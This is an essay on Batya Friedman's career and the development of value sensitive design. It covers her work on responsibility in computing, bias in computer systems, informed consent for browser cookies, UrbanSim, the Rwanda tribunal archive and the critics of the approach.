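# The career of Batya Friedman and the origins of value sensitive design

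## Who is Batya Friedman, and how did she come to study values in computing?

Batya Friedman is an American computing researcher and a professor emerita at the University of Washington Information School. She developed value sensitive design (VSD), an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values in a principled way throughout the process. She began that work in the 1990s while teaching at a small college in Maine, when few computer scientists considered privacy or fairness part of their technical work.

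Value sensitive design grew out of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Other fields have since adopted it, including architecture, civil engineering, computer security, energy, legal theory, moral philosophy and transportation, according to the National Academy of Engineering. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, made Friedman a fellow in its 2021 class.

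Friedman uses "human values" to mean what people consider important in their lives, with a focus on ethics and morality. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab, her group at the university, lists privacy in public, trust, freedom from bias, safety, human dignity and calmness among the values she has worked on.

A doorbell with a built-in camera shows how the approach works. The householder who installs it and checks the picture on a phone is a direct stakeholder, meaning a person who uses the technology. The courier, the children next door and passers-by are indirect stakeholders, because the doorbell affects them although they do not use it. A conventional usability study would mainly test whether the householder can set up the doorbell and understand its alerts. A designer who follows VSD would also examine how the camera affects the people in front of it, who never agreed to any terms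 and cannot change its settings.

The answers affect engineering decisions, such as how much of the street the lens captures and how long the company keeps the recordings. The answers can also conflict. A wide view that makes the householder feel safe may also record the neighbour's front door, so a designer has to consider safety and privacy together. "Human values don't exist in isolation," Friedman told Doug Parry, who profiled her for the UW Information School's *iNews 2022* (2022). Parry contrasts this approach with design that considers only a narrow set of concerns, such as efficiency and productivity.

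### Berkeley

Friedman studied at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Her engineering classes had about 100 students, and she was typically one of a few women. Computers were spreading through workplaces, but most people did not yet deal with them in daily life. According to Parry, people in the field focused on extending what the technology could do and gave little thought to its effects on society.

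There is little evidence that Friedman's later concern for people whom designers overlook came from those classrooms. When she explains her motives, she talks about questions that computing had neglected and does not mention the make-up of her classes.

Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor and a leader in HCI, met Friedman early and became a longtime mentor and colleague. In 2022 he said they had met more than 40 years earlier, which would be no later than about 1982. He recalled that "she always had a sense of the people involved, not just the things involved," and told the UW Information School that computing ethics and social issues attracted her when few others in the young field were asking about them. His account deserves some caution because it is a friend's recollection after four decades, published in a magazine that set out to honour her. But if he has the date roughly right, Friedman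 was asking these questions some six years before she finished her doctorate and a decade or more before she had a name for her approach.

Friedman took both her BA and her PhD at Berkeley, according to the National Academy of Engineering and her own lab, though neither gives a subject. Her first degree was in computer science and mathematics. She received her doctorate in 1988 from Berkeley's School of Education, in the learning sciences, a field that studies how people learn and how to design better conditions for learning. The ranking site AcademicInfluence, in its profile *Batya Friedman*, instead lists a bachelor's degree, a master's and a PhD, all in computer science. This is probably an error, since neither the academy nor the lab mentions a master's degree, and it is easy to assume that a professor of computing has a doctorate in computing.

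Part of Friedman's method came from her dissertation, an ethnographic study of computer use in schools. Ethnographers spend long periods in a setting, watching what people do and asking them about it, rather than giving them tasks in a laboratory. Her first degree was in computer science and mathematics, so this was a considerable change in what she studied. A programmer can judge software by whether it runs correctly and fast. In a school, its use also depends on teachers, timetables and rules about who can use the machines, and adults, rather than the pupils who use the computers, usually buy them.

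Friedman remained interested in how young people think about technology. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's publication list includes a 1997 study, which she wrote alone, of how adolescents understand property, privacy and electronic information. It appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, a journal that covers both computing and psychology. The subject would have suited a school of education at least as well as a computer science department.

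### Mills and Colby

After her doctorate, Friedman spent a short time at Mills College in Oakland, California, which at the time admitted only women as undergraduates. She then moved to Colby College, a small liberal arts college in Maine, as its first faculty hire in computing.

The dates of these moves are approximate. Friedman has been on the Washington faculty since 1999, according to the University of Washington's *iSchool professor Batya Friedman named 2012-13 University Faculty Lecturer* (2012), and Parry says she spent about ten years at Colby, which would mean she arrived there around 1989. Since she finished her PhD in 1988, that leaves only a year or so for Mills. But "ten years" may well be a round number, and a start at Colby in 1990 or 1991 would fit the rest of the chronology just as well.

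As the first hire, Friedman was free to build Colby's undergraduate major in computer science herself, which she did over her decade there. At a large engineering school, a new assistant professor would have joined a department with established courses and senior colleagues to defend them. The liberal arts setting also helped, because students divided their time between the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, and a computing student could be reading moral philosophy or sociology in the same term. Friedman has described the freedom she had at Colby to pursue the connection between computing practice, technical design and human values. But an undergraduate college has no doctoral programme through which a professor can pass on a method, and her first PhD student, Nathan Freier, graduated only in 2007, at Washington.

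Parry calls the Colby major "humanistic", which implies more than a computing degree with an ethics lecture added. The best guide to what Friedman had in mind is *Educating Computer Scientists: Linking the Social and Technical* (Friedman and Kahn, 1994), a seven-page article she wrote with the psychologist Peter Kahn, who was also her co-author on several research papers. It appeared in the January issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the society's monthly magazine, which goes to practising computer scientists as well as teachers. The article argues that computer scientists need an education that connects the social and technical sides of their work.

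"Linking" here means teaching the social and the technical together. In a class on databases, for instance, students who are deciding which fields a medical record should contain can also discuss who will be able to read it and change the design accordingly, so that the social question becomes part of getting the technical answer right. A department can more easily add a separate course on computers and society, perhaps taught by a visiting philosopher, and leave everything else as it was. Students may then conclude that the real work happens in the programming courses and that ethics is a matter of opinion, which they can deal with in one afternoon a week.

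There are fair objections to this way of teaching. It is hard for instructors, most of whom trained only in computing and may handle moral argument badly. It also takes time from a crowded syllabus. When a topic is part of every course, instructors may each leave it to someone else, whereas a separate course at least guarantees some hours and a teacher who knows the literature. Friedman was well placed to avoid this last problem at Colby because she was designing the whole programme. A large department with many instructors would have found it harder to do the same.

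By the end of 1995, other computing educators were also arguing that an ethical issue in computer science has technical, social and ethical dimensions, and that studying each one separately gives some insight but misses how they interact.

Colby has returned to the subject more recently. In *Building an Ethical Sensibility*, Kardelen Koldas interviewed Stacy Doore, an assistant professor of computer science there, about her computing ethics class and a wider project that gives faculty tools to teach ethics across the curriculum. Doore's class looks at the effects of technology from the perspective of the people who create it, and in that respect it is close to what Friedman wanted in the 1990s. It is unclear whether any of this descends from the major Friedman designed. Much of her original design probably lapsed after she left, since a college that had kept a fully integrated programme would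 have had less need for a new project to spread ethics through its courses.

### Working from the inside

Friedman remembers the early years at Colby as intellectually solitary. She told Parry that anybody who searched for work on values and computing "would come up with nothing". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, since people were writing about the subject. Her lab's publication list includes a paper she gave in 1992 at a conference called Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing, and an article she and Kahn published that year appeared in a journal issue on computer ethics.

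Her complaint is more accurate as a description of computing research itself. A scholar of computer ethics could analyse an existing system and say what was wrong with it, but Friedman built information systems and wanted some assurance beforehand that hers would protect people's privacy, reduce injustice and support relationships of trust. She needed theory and research methods that a designer could use during the work, and she looked for them partly in sociology and in applied moral philosophy, the branch of ethics that deals with practical cases.

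Friedman stayed in computing, though she could have left to write about technology from either of those disciplines, and her doctorate in education had already taken her some distance from engineering. She explained, "I wanted to do it as an insider, not as an outside critic." She hoped to provide leadership for the field and thought calls for change would persuade more people if they came from someone within it.

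The argument is partly about tone. Engineers who hear that their profession has behaved badly may reasonably suspect that the speaker does not know what the work involves, and a colleague who writes software herself is harder to dismiss. The argument is also about timing. By the time an outside critic can examine a product, its makers have usually made the important decisions, such as what data it collects and what it does by default. Someone on the design team can raise the same concern while the product is still easy to change.

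Outsiders have their own advantages, since they have no obligations to the field and can more easily conclude that a product should not exist. A researcher who wants practitioners to adopt her methods has some incentive to assume that the project will go ahead and to ask only how to improve it. But according to Parry, Friedman also asks whether a technology is "something we even need in the first place". A design team that took this question seriously would sometimes have to stop work. How often a team inside a company is free to do so depends less on the designer's method than on who employs her.

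## How did value sensitive design take shape in the 1990s?

Friedman spent several papers developing the theory she had found missing. The earliest important one, *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*, is about blame. She and Kahn published it in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 1992, and Weckert (2007) reprinted it in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. At the time, public interest in responsible computing mostly followed disasters, such as the fatal overdoses that a radiation machine called the Therac-25 had given cancer patients. Friedman and Kahn wanted "responsible computing" to mean more than damage control, so they began by asking who or what can be responsible for an action.

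### Human agency

Their opening case is a hospital system that monitors a patient in intensive care and adjusts the drugs automatically. They ask whether the system could be even partly morally responsible if it gave the wrong drug because its programmers did not foresee an unusual patient.

Friedman and Kahn compare two deaths. In one, the ground settles and a boulder rolls onto a hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes the boulder. Only the person who pushed it is responsible, because only that person acted intentionally. Moral agency, the capacity to act intentionally and bear responsibility for what one does, therefore requires beliefs, desires, understanding and will.

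Some researchers in artificial intelligence thought machines could have such states. John McCarthy had claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot or too cold. Friedman and Kahn see two ways to defend the comparison with people. One is to say that human intentions are by-products that never cause anything. They concede nobody can disprove this, but they know of no evidence for it, and anyone who believed it would have to give up the difference between accidental and deliberate harm.

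The other defence is that machines have, or will have, mental states like ours. Against this, Friedman and Kahn use the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Searle imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them by shape. The answers he passes out look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that it attaches no meaning to them either.

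This is the weakest step in the paper. Searle's argument had already drawn 26 published commentaries. Friedman and Kahn judge that he had defended it well, but they don't go through the commentaries. They also limit their conclusion to computers "as we can conceive of them today", although Searle's argument, if it works, covers any machine that does nothing but run a program. Philosophers have continued to disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes some who reconsider what moral agency is and others who rethink responsibility itself. But Friedman and Kahn hardly needed Searle's argument for their practical purpose. Few people other than McCarthy would have credited a drug controller of 1992 with beliefs, so only the people who built, bought and ran it could be blamed.

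The rest of the paper is about designs that make this hard to see. A system can give its users mechanical roles, so that they stop feeling accountable, or it can appear to be an agent, so that they blame it instead. Friedman and Kahn find these distortions in three common practices.

One design practice that can obscure human responsibility is giving software a human manner. In a simulated nuclear accident, plant operators expected an advisory program to know about cooling system failures that nobody had entered into it, even though they had received instruction on its limits. Friedman and Kahn prefer interfaces in which the user acts directly on objects, such as dragging a picture of a file onto a picture of a trash can, because it is then clear that the user threw the file away.

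Another is handing decisions over to a computer. APACHE was a computer model, not yet in clinical use, for judging when to withdraw life support. If it switched off the equipment itself, it would look like a decision-maker, and the staff could distance themselves from the death. Some of its developers recommended using it only to advise staff, but Friedman and Kahn doubt that this is enough. After years of good advice, staff might follow it automatically, and a doctor who disagreed would seem to be challenging the whole medical community. APACHE would then be making the decisions in practice, even though its program hadn't changed. As a safeguard, they suggest participatory design, in which future users help to design the system, as hospital nurses had done with a record-keeping system.

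The third practice Friedman and Kahn criticize is handing over teaching to computers. A tutoring program for the programming language LISP interrupted students whenever they departed from its solution, even if their own would have worked. Friedman and Kahn think this takes responsibility for learning away from the student. They contrast it with schools where pupils decide the privacy policy for their e-mail.

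The point about APACHE is the most persuasive in the paper because it holds whatever one thinks about machine minds, but it was only a prediction. Friedman and Kahn knew they could not learn from philosophy how people think about computers, so they ended the paper by calling for interviews and observations.

### Asking students whom they blame

Friedman and her student Lynette Millett carried out such interviews for *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995) to find out whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates at a leading research university in California for about an hour and a half each. All were men. The researchers had tried to recruit as many women as men, but too few women were enrolled.

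The students first said whether they thought computers could make decisions and have intentions. They then considered two cases, one in which a medical system gives a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which an employment system rejects a qualified worker. Each case came in three versions: the computer ran alone, someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or a qualified person (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

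| Students' view | Share of the 29 |
|---|---|
| Computers can make decisions | 79% |
| Computers can have intentions | 45% |
| Computers have at least one of these capacities | 83% |
| Computers have both | 41% |
| The computer itself is to blame for the error (average across the stories) | 21% |

The students' explanations make the first four figures less startling. Every student who said that computers make decisions also said that these differ from human decisions. Nearly all the students, whether or not they thought computers make decisions, described them as machines that follow fixed rules. They disagreed only about whether following rules counts as deciding. Those who said that computers have intentions could not explain their view, even when the interviewer pressed them.

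The 21% amounts to about six people. Even if the participants had been a random sample of similar students, which they were not, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to nearly 40%. Friedman and Millett found no significant difference between the three versions of each story, but a study this small could detect only a large difference, so the result does not show that a physician's presence makes no difference to whom people blame.

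It is also unclear what the six meant by "blame". When students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons referred to its part in the chain of events, whereas 80% of their reasons for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Some of these students may have used the word as people do when they blame ice for a crash, without thinking that the ice did wrong. So the study shows that a few technically trained people will blame a computer in a serious interview, but not how common this is or whether they regard the computer as a moral agent.

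Other researchers had found that people respond to computers socially, and some of them wanted designers to exploit this. Friedman and Millett instead advised designers to design systems that make clear which human being is responsible for the results.

### Bias in computer systems

Friedman did her best-known work of this period with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher then at Princeton University's Center for Human Values. They were presenting it by August 1992, and a short version, *Discerning bias in computer systems* (1993), followed at a conference in Amsterdam. The full article, *Bias in Computer Systems*, came out in July 1996 in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*.

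"Bias in Computer Systems" opens with the example of airline reservation systems. Sabre, owned by American Airlines, and Apollo, owned by United, dominated the American market in the 1980s. A travel agent typed in what the customer wanted, and the system searched for suitable flights and ranked them. It favoured nonstop flights, direct routes and short travel times, which seem like reasonable criteria, but it also favoured journeys that stayed with a single airline.

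A traveller going from Phoenix to London might fly to New York with American, then continue with either American or British Airways. The traveller has to change planes and go through customs either way, but the system ranks American's flight higher because it keeps the whole journey on one airline. An international carrier with few or no flights inside the United States could rarely offer a single-airline journey, however good its service to London.

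The display made this worse. Each screen showed only two to five options, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so even a small advantage in the ranking could decide whether a rival airline survived. Travellers had good reason to think that an independent agent described their options accurately. Most of the other airlines complained to the antitrust division of the US Justice Department.

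Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. A credit program that gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is biased, but one that turns down applicants who consistently fail to pay their bills is not, because its discrimination is fair. If a random fault lowers the rating of someone with an ethnic surname, the result is unfair but not systematic, since it could have happened to anybody. In the Gulf War, a systematic timing error made Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and at least 28 Americans died. This was not bias, because the error did not unfairly favour one group over another.

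They examined 17 systems in fields including banking, medicine, education and law, mostly through published accounts, and sorted the biases they found by origin.

**Preexisting bias** comes from society, or from the people who commission or design a system. One example is the national programme that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, using ranked lists from students and hospitals. Suppose there are two students and two hospitals, and each student's favourite hospital prefers the other student. The algorithm gave both hospitals their first choice and both students their second, although it could as easily have done the reverse. Its defenders replied that hospitals had the advantage before computers were used, which Friedman and Nissenbaum take as evidence that the bias predated the system. To counter preexisting bias, they recommend questioning a system's specifications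 as early as the first talks with the client, and running field tests that include people designers often overlook.

**Technical bias** comes from the limits of hardware or software, or from the way designers solve a technical problem. When many people shared one computer in the 1960s, a common scheduling method ran short jobs first, so a long job could in principle wait all day. Some users learned to stop their long jobs and restart them, which put them back at the front of the queue. Friedman and Nissenbaum compare the method to a supermarket where anyone with fewer than ten items may go ahead of other shoppers. The example is debatable, because putting short jobs first spares many people a long wait by making a few wait somewhat longer, and Friedman and Nissenbaum accept that there may be no solution that is fair to everyone. They advise designers to imagine each technical choice in use.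 For example, an alphabetical list is easier to search, but a random order is fairer to those whose names come late in the alphabet.

**Emergent bias** appears only after people start using a system, when knowledge, values or the users change. Few married couples entered the medical match when it began. More couples applied as more women became doctors, but the program placed one partner first and then looked for a nearby job for the other. It could leave a couple with one good job and one poor one in Boston when two good jobs were available in New York. Friedman and Nissenbaum suggest that designers plan for the uses they can reasonably expect, state on an early screen who the system is meant for, and correct it when circumstances change. The administrators of the match eventually changed the algorithm.

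Nobody can foresee every change in how people will use a system. Weckert similarly argues that any ethics that tries to guide a technology in advance depends on prediction, and recommends continually revisiting the ethical questions as the technology develops. The advice to correct a system later is therefore the most useful of the three suggestions, though it works only if someone still maintains the system and has a reason to care.

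The categories describe causes, so a designer has to find out how a bias arose to choose the right remedy. One system can fit several categories. Friedman and Nissenbaum treat the airline case as technical bias, because a small screen made the ranking so important. They add that the same ranking rule would be emergent bias if a system designed for domestic airlines later included international ones. If an airline's executives had asked for the rule to hurt competitors, it would also fit the definition of preexisting bias.

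The framework also cannot determine what is fair. City hospitals filled their places through the medical match far more easily than rural ones, but Friedman and Nissenbaum decline to call this bias because it reflected what the applicants wanted. They admit that reasonable people might disagree. Their set of 17 systems, drawn largely from published reports, does not show how common any kind of bias was.

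Friedman and Nissenbaum recognize that an airline may want the biased ranking and that a designer who objects alone has little power. They therefore argue that the profession should count freedom from bias among its standards for a good system, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency, so that a designer who speaks up has the support of colleagues and an accepted norm. Their three categories of bias have lasted, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes them in its account of how algorithmic bias became an academic field in the late 1990s.

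### A name and a programme

By 1996 Friedman had studied responsibility and bias, and she and Nissenbaum were adding a third value, autonomy. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), a proposal for a conference workshop, describes a colleague, "Jim", who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office. After his first call he realised that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he attached an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone. The design had taken away his control over who could see and hear him, even though nobody had set out to spy on him.

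Later that year Friedman published "Value-Sensitive Design" in *interactions*, an ACM magazine. Friedman and her Washington colleague David Hendry write in their book *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) that the term first appeared in this article. The article drew on the agency paper, the bias framework and the autonomy workshop. These became parts of one project under the new name, because responsibility, fairness and autonomy were all human values that a designer could protect or damage. Other researchers could take up further values in the same way.

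Friedman then edited *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology* (1997) to show how wide the project could be. The book has 17 chapters, about half of them new. The first part analyses values in design and includes the bias article. The second is about whether designers should treat computers as persons, and includes Friedman's papers with Kahn and Millett alongside work by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who had argued that computers are social actors. The third is about practice, with chapters on workplace databases, a decision to remove a hardware switch, access for all users in a communications company, and privacy on computerised highways.

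Other people wrote all four of those practical chapters. Friedman's own three are a philosophical argument, an interview study and an analysis of existing systems. VSD would later combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which means analysing the values at stake, studying the people affected, and examining or building the technology. In 1997 Friedman's own work still involved little building of technology, and none of her three chapters describes a technology she had designed by the new approach.

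Two workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation helped bring in people who could work on value sensitive design (VSD). Friedman organised the first in Washington, DC, in May 1999, and set out a research agenda there with Nissenbaum, Winograd, the computer scientist Edward Felten and the HCI researcher Jonathan Grudin. She organised the second, in Seattle in September 2000, with Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. It had nearly 30 participants from fields including computer security, philosophy, software development and participatory design. Nass was among them, so not everyone there agreed with Friedman. Friedman and Hendry report that many participants in the two workshops went on to write about VSD or to deal explicitly with human values in their technical work.

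### Where it began

VSD began before Friedman joined the University of Washington in 1999. She had published the term in 1996, and the edited volume followed in 1997. Some accounts mistakenly place the start of VSD at the university, which is understandable because the VSD research lab is there.

VSD began as a named approach in 1996, but 1992 is a fair date for its roots. Friedman and Hendry trace the three-part method back to the 1992 paper, which analysed agency, drew lessons for technical design and called for empirical work. In hindsight, Friedman may see more of a plan in that paper than there was, and the empirical part was then only a proposal.

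The 1992 paper's byline lists Friedman at Mills, but its address for correspondence is at Colby. She probably wrote it at Mills and moved shortly before it appeared, which would put her arrival at Colby nearer to 1991 than to 1989. The interviews, the bias article, the 1996 article and the book all came out while she was at Colby, so it has the best claim to be the birthplace of VSD. But VSD was never the work of a local team there. Kahn was in Houston when the agency paper appeared, and Nissenbaum was at Princeton. Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information let Friedman and Nissenbaum use its facilities in December 1993, issued an early version of the bias article and co-published the 1997 volume.

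It is not clear from the joint papers who wrote what. Nissenbaum worked on bias and autonomy, and her own research on accountability became a chapter of the 1997 book. The bias article's careful distinction between unfairness and mere error probably reflects her training. Kahn contributed to the argument about agency and to the 1994 article on teaching. He was the psychologist, but the interview methods may have come from Friedman. She had studied at Berkeley under Elliot Turiel, whose book on moral development the 1992 paper cites, and she ran the 1995 interviews without Kahn. Nissenbaum attended both workshops, and Kahn came to the second, by which time he and Friedman were both working at Washington.

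## What did she build at the University of Washington?

In 1999 Friedman and Kahn moved to Seattle and joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab (VSD Lab). Friedman worked in the Information School, Kahn in psychology and Borning in computer science and engineering. Borning had been on the faculty since 1980 and was known for programming languages in which a programmer states a relationship, such as two lines staying parallel, and the computer works out how to maintain it. Friedman had built little technology in her research at Colby, and she now had a colleague who knew how to build complicated systems.

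In the preface to their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry write that "no other person has contributed so much" to VSD as Borning. They also list eleven awards from the US National Science Foundation, which had funded the work since 1998.

### The Informatics major

Michael Eisenberg, who was establishing the Information School when Friedman arrived, assigned her to develop its Informatics major, an undergraduate degree in information and computing. According to Parry's profile for the UW Information School, she gave it the humanistic view of computing she had formed in Maine. It was the second computing major she had designed in about ten years, but this time the university already had a computer science department. Students who wanted a purely technical degree could go there, which probably made it easier to keep social questions in Informatics.

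The school admitted 168 students to the Informatics major in 2014 and more than 300 in 2022, when it planned to reach 600 a year by 2025. This growth is weak evidence that Friedman's view of computing attracts students, because many applicants probably want jobs in the technology industry. The school's 2022 alumni notes list many Informatics graduates starting as software engineers and product managers at companies such as Google and Amazon.

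### Cookies and consent

VSD combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and Friedman's work on web browsers shows how they work together. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer to recognise the browser later. A shop can use one to keep track of what is in a basket. An advertising company whose images appear on many sites can use a "third-party" cookie to follow someone from one site to the next.

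In the conceptual investigation, Friedman and her colleagues worked out what informed consent would mean in a browser. The idea is familiar from medicine, where patients should know what a procedure involves and be free to refuse it. The team divided informed consent into five criteria.

| Criterion | What it means for cookies |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The user receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms |
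| Comprehension | The user understands that information |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or manipulates the user into accepting |
| Competence | The user is capable of making the decision, as a young child may not be |
| Agreement | The user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later |

The technical investigation began with existing software. In *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), Millett, Friedman and Felten traced how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer changed over the five years from 1995. They found that the browsers had improved but still had six problems, and proposed a remedy for each. Both browsers still accepted every cookie by default without informing new users. The optional warnings did not explain how a particular cookie might help or harm the user. Internet Explorer users who objected to third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

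Friedman, Felten and Daniel Howe then redesigned how Mozilla handled cookies, which they could do because its code was open source. They added a panel at the side of the window, where a coloured entry appeared whenever a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could ignore the panel, or click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it. A prompt for every cookie would nominally have met several of the criteria, but users would soon have clicked anything to dismiss it.

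In the empirical investigation, the team tried the design on users during the work. The project also changed the consent model, whose later versions include a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The three investigations in VSD have no fixed order, and a team may return to any of them.

Small user tests can show whether people notice and understand a panel, but not what millions of people would agree to if every browser had one. The sixth criterion is still relevant, though. Many websites now ask for consent with a banner that covers the page, and visitors who click "accept" to get rid of it may not understand what they have agreed to.

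Indirect stakeholders hardly figure in the cookie project, but they mattered more in another early study. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues gave office workers large screens showing live video of the scene outside, as a substitute for a window. The view might benefit the workers, but the people walking through it had not chosen to be on camera, so the researchers had to consider their privacy too.

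### Whose values go into a simulation?

UrbanSim is a computer simulation of how land use, transport and the environment in a city region affect one another over decades. Borning and Friedman worked on it with the urban planner Paul Waddell. Planners can run it once with a new motorway and once with a light rail line, and compare where people would live and how they would travel.

Residents of a region rarely want the same outcome. One may care most about the environment, while another wants room for businesses to expand or shops within walking distance. If the developers had built their own preferences into UrbanSim, residents who disagreed would have had good reason to reject its results. But the developers could not keep values out entirely, because somebody has to decide which results the program reports.

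The team therefore separated the values it would deliberately support (fairness, accountability and a democratic society) from those of particular stakeholders. It concluded that a commitment to democracy meant the simulation should not favour any stakeholder's values in advance, and should let people judge each plan by what mattered to them. UrbanSim does this through indicators, measures calculated from a simulation run, such as population density or the share of trips by public transport. The team wrote neutral documentation for the indicators, and outside organisations could present the ones they thought important and argue for them under their own names.

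The VSD Lab's *About VSD* now also distinguishes designers' personal values, which is useful because designers can easily mistake their own preferences for the public's. The UrbanSim solution is limited, though, because UrbanSim has no indicator for anything the model cannot calculate, such as people's attachment to an old neighbourhood, however many residents care about it. Yetim also pointed out in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* (2011) that the developers could adapt UrbanSim to new concerns, but it gave people no means of raising them.

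A simulation can show different people different indicators, but most products need a single decision, so Jessica Miller, a student in the lab, worked with Friedman and others to develop a method called value dams and flows. A dam is a feature that some people, even just a few, oppose so strongly that their resistance can stop a whole group from using the system. A flow is a feature that many people want. Designers remove the dams first, then add as many flows as they can.

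Miller and her colleagues used the method on CodeCOOP, a tool for sharing knowledge within an organisation. Early on, they asked how using it might harm people's reputations, for instance if someone posted a silly question, and they addressed the problem before building the system. The designers of a similar tool, BlueReach, had thought of reputation only as a reward for good answers, and discovered after a disappointing launch that fear of looking foolish was keeping people away. This is some of the best evidence that VSD changes results, but it comes from two projects in different settings, and other differences between them may explain why one did better.

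### Rwanda and multi-lifespan design

One of Friedman's projects concerned the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which 800,000 people died in less than 100 days. As the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda was finishing its work, she led a team that included legal experts and videographers to Africa, where they filmed 49 interviews with judges, prosecutors, investigators, interpreters, defence lawyers and others who had served on it. The University of Washington believed these were the first interviews with people serving on a war crimes tribunal.

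The resulting archive, Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, is open to anyone online, and the team built a tool that lets the public help curate it. By 2012 Friedman had selected about a dozen of the interviews to show to groups in Rwanda as a way to help with healing, though it is hard to establish whether they did help. The archive records the court's staff, so it can't replace the testimony of survivors or of the accused.

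The project is closely tied to multi-lifespan design, the design of information systems for problems unlikely to be solved within one human lifetime, such as recovery from genocide. Friedman told Parry that in 20 or 50 years people may have questions about the present that they can answer only if somebody collects the material now, and that those who begin such work will not finish it. Designers of such systems therefore have to decide how people will read the files when today's software is gone, and who will look after them once the original team has retired.

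Friedman and Lisa Nathan, then a doctoral student, began their work on multi-lifespan design in 2007. The UW Information School dates the first of its transitional justice studies to 2008, so the idea did not come simply from the interviews. In its 2012 announcement, the University of Washington describes multi-lifespan design as something Friedman used to plan the project. The project probably shaped multi-lifespan design too, since the work in Rwanda lasted about a decade and produced methods that the lab didn't have at the start. The VSD Lab's *Projects* credits it with a multi-lifespan timeline, which prompts people to think across generations before they propose a design, and with a form of co-design (designing together with the people affected) for the same long periods. Daisy Yoo, another doctoral student, did much of this later work.

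Multi-lifespan design is hard to evaluate because nobody who starts such a project will live to see whether it succeeds. In the meantime, researchers can check whether the archive still works and whether Rwandans use it.

### Hendry, the cards and the book

David Hendry, an HCI researcher in the Information School, began working with Friedman a few years after she arrived and has run the lab with her. Much of their joint work has gone into making VSD something other people can learn. Hendry told Parry that they preferred to repeat a piece of research until they had found its limitations, and they published slowly as a result.

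The Envisioning Cards are the lab's main teaching tool. They grew out of a 2008 paper by Nathan, Friedman and three colleagues on imagining the long-term effects of a system. A set has 32 cards, a sand timer and a booklet. Twenty-eight have a theme and a short activity on one side and a picture on the other. Each of these belongs to one of four categories: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology spreads widely). The other four are blank so teams can add their own. A group designing a doorbell camera might draw a stakeholder card, turn over the timer and spend a few minutes listing everyone who walks past the door.

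According to the VSD Lab, designers in the United States have used the cards to think about how a mobile phone might protect homeless young people, and designers in East Africa have used them in planning national health care systems. Until about 2012, though, the documented uses were in classrooms, at conference workshops and in projects with members connected to the lab. These uses show that people can work with the cards, but not that teams who use them build better products.

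Friedman and Hendry spent seven years writing *Value Sensitive Design*, which MIT Press published in 2019. The book brings together the approach's theory, methods and applications, which readers previously had to piece together from articles, chapters and an encyclopedia entry. Its chapter on method expands *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), which described 14 methods.

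### What the critics said

By the time the book came out, other researchers had been criticising VSD for more than a decade. Some criticised a list, published by Friedman and Kahn in 2003, of 12 human values that often matter in technology, including privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that the list favoured values HCI researchers already studied, and that a designer who began with it might miss what the people affected cared about. They wanted designers to start with fieldwork, such as interviewing people about photographs, which lets participants steer the conversation.

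VSD's empirical investigations partly answer this objection, since they should reveal when a designer has started with the wrong values. The Envisioning Cards are also looser than the list, since they prompt discussion and leave room for additions. A short list can even help a team that has no time for fieldwork and would otherwise rely on whatever came to mind. The objection is therefore much weaker now, except against teams that go through the cards and never talk to anyone outside the team.

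The criticism that VSD's claims of universality go too far came from inside the lab. *Next steps for value sensitive design* (Borning and Muller, 2012) disputed the position that some values hold in every culture, even if people express them differently. Borning had co-founded the lab 13 years earlier and knew the approach well. He and Michael Muller, a specialist in participatory design, warned that people who believe in universal values may come to see their own group as the keeper of those values and impose them on others. They also thought the claim had discouraged researchers from taking up VSD.

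They proposed that VSD take no position on whether values are universal and leave researchers to defend their own view in each project. They also asked authors to say more about themselves, quote participants more fully, and acknowledge that Western, upper-middle-class academics had drawn up the lists of values.

Friedman and Kahn argued that human welfare and the ownership of property matter everywhere, but accepted that cultures differ over other values, such as cooperation and competition. Where values differ, they wrote, a system may suit only one culture unless its designers make it adaptable. Even so, Borning and Muller's position is more convincing. The cookie panel would have been just as useful if only some cultures valued privacy, and UrbanSim worked by leaving stakeholders' values open. VSD can drop the claim of universality and lose little. Some of the lab's work already met the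 request for openness about the researchers, notably the studies of homeless young people by Hendry and his student Jill Woelfer. Borning remained a close collaborator, as the 2017 survey shows.

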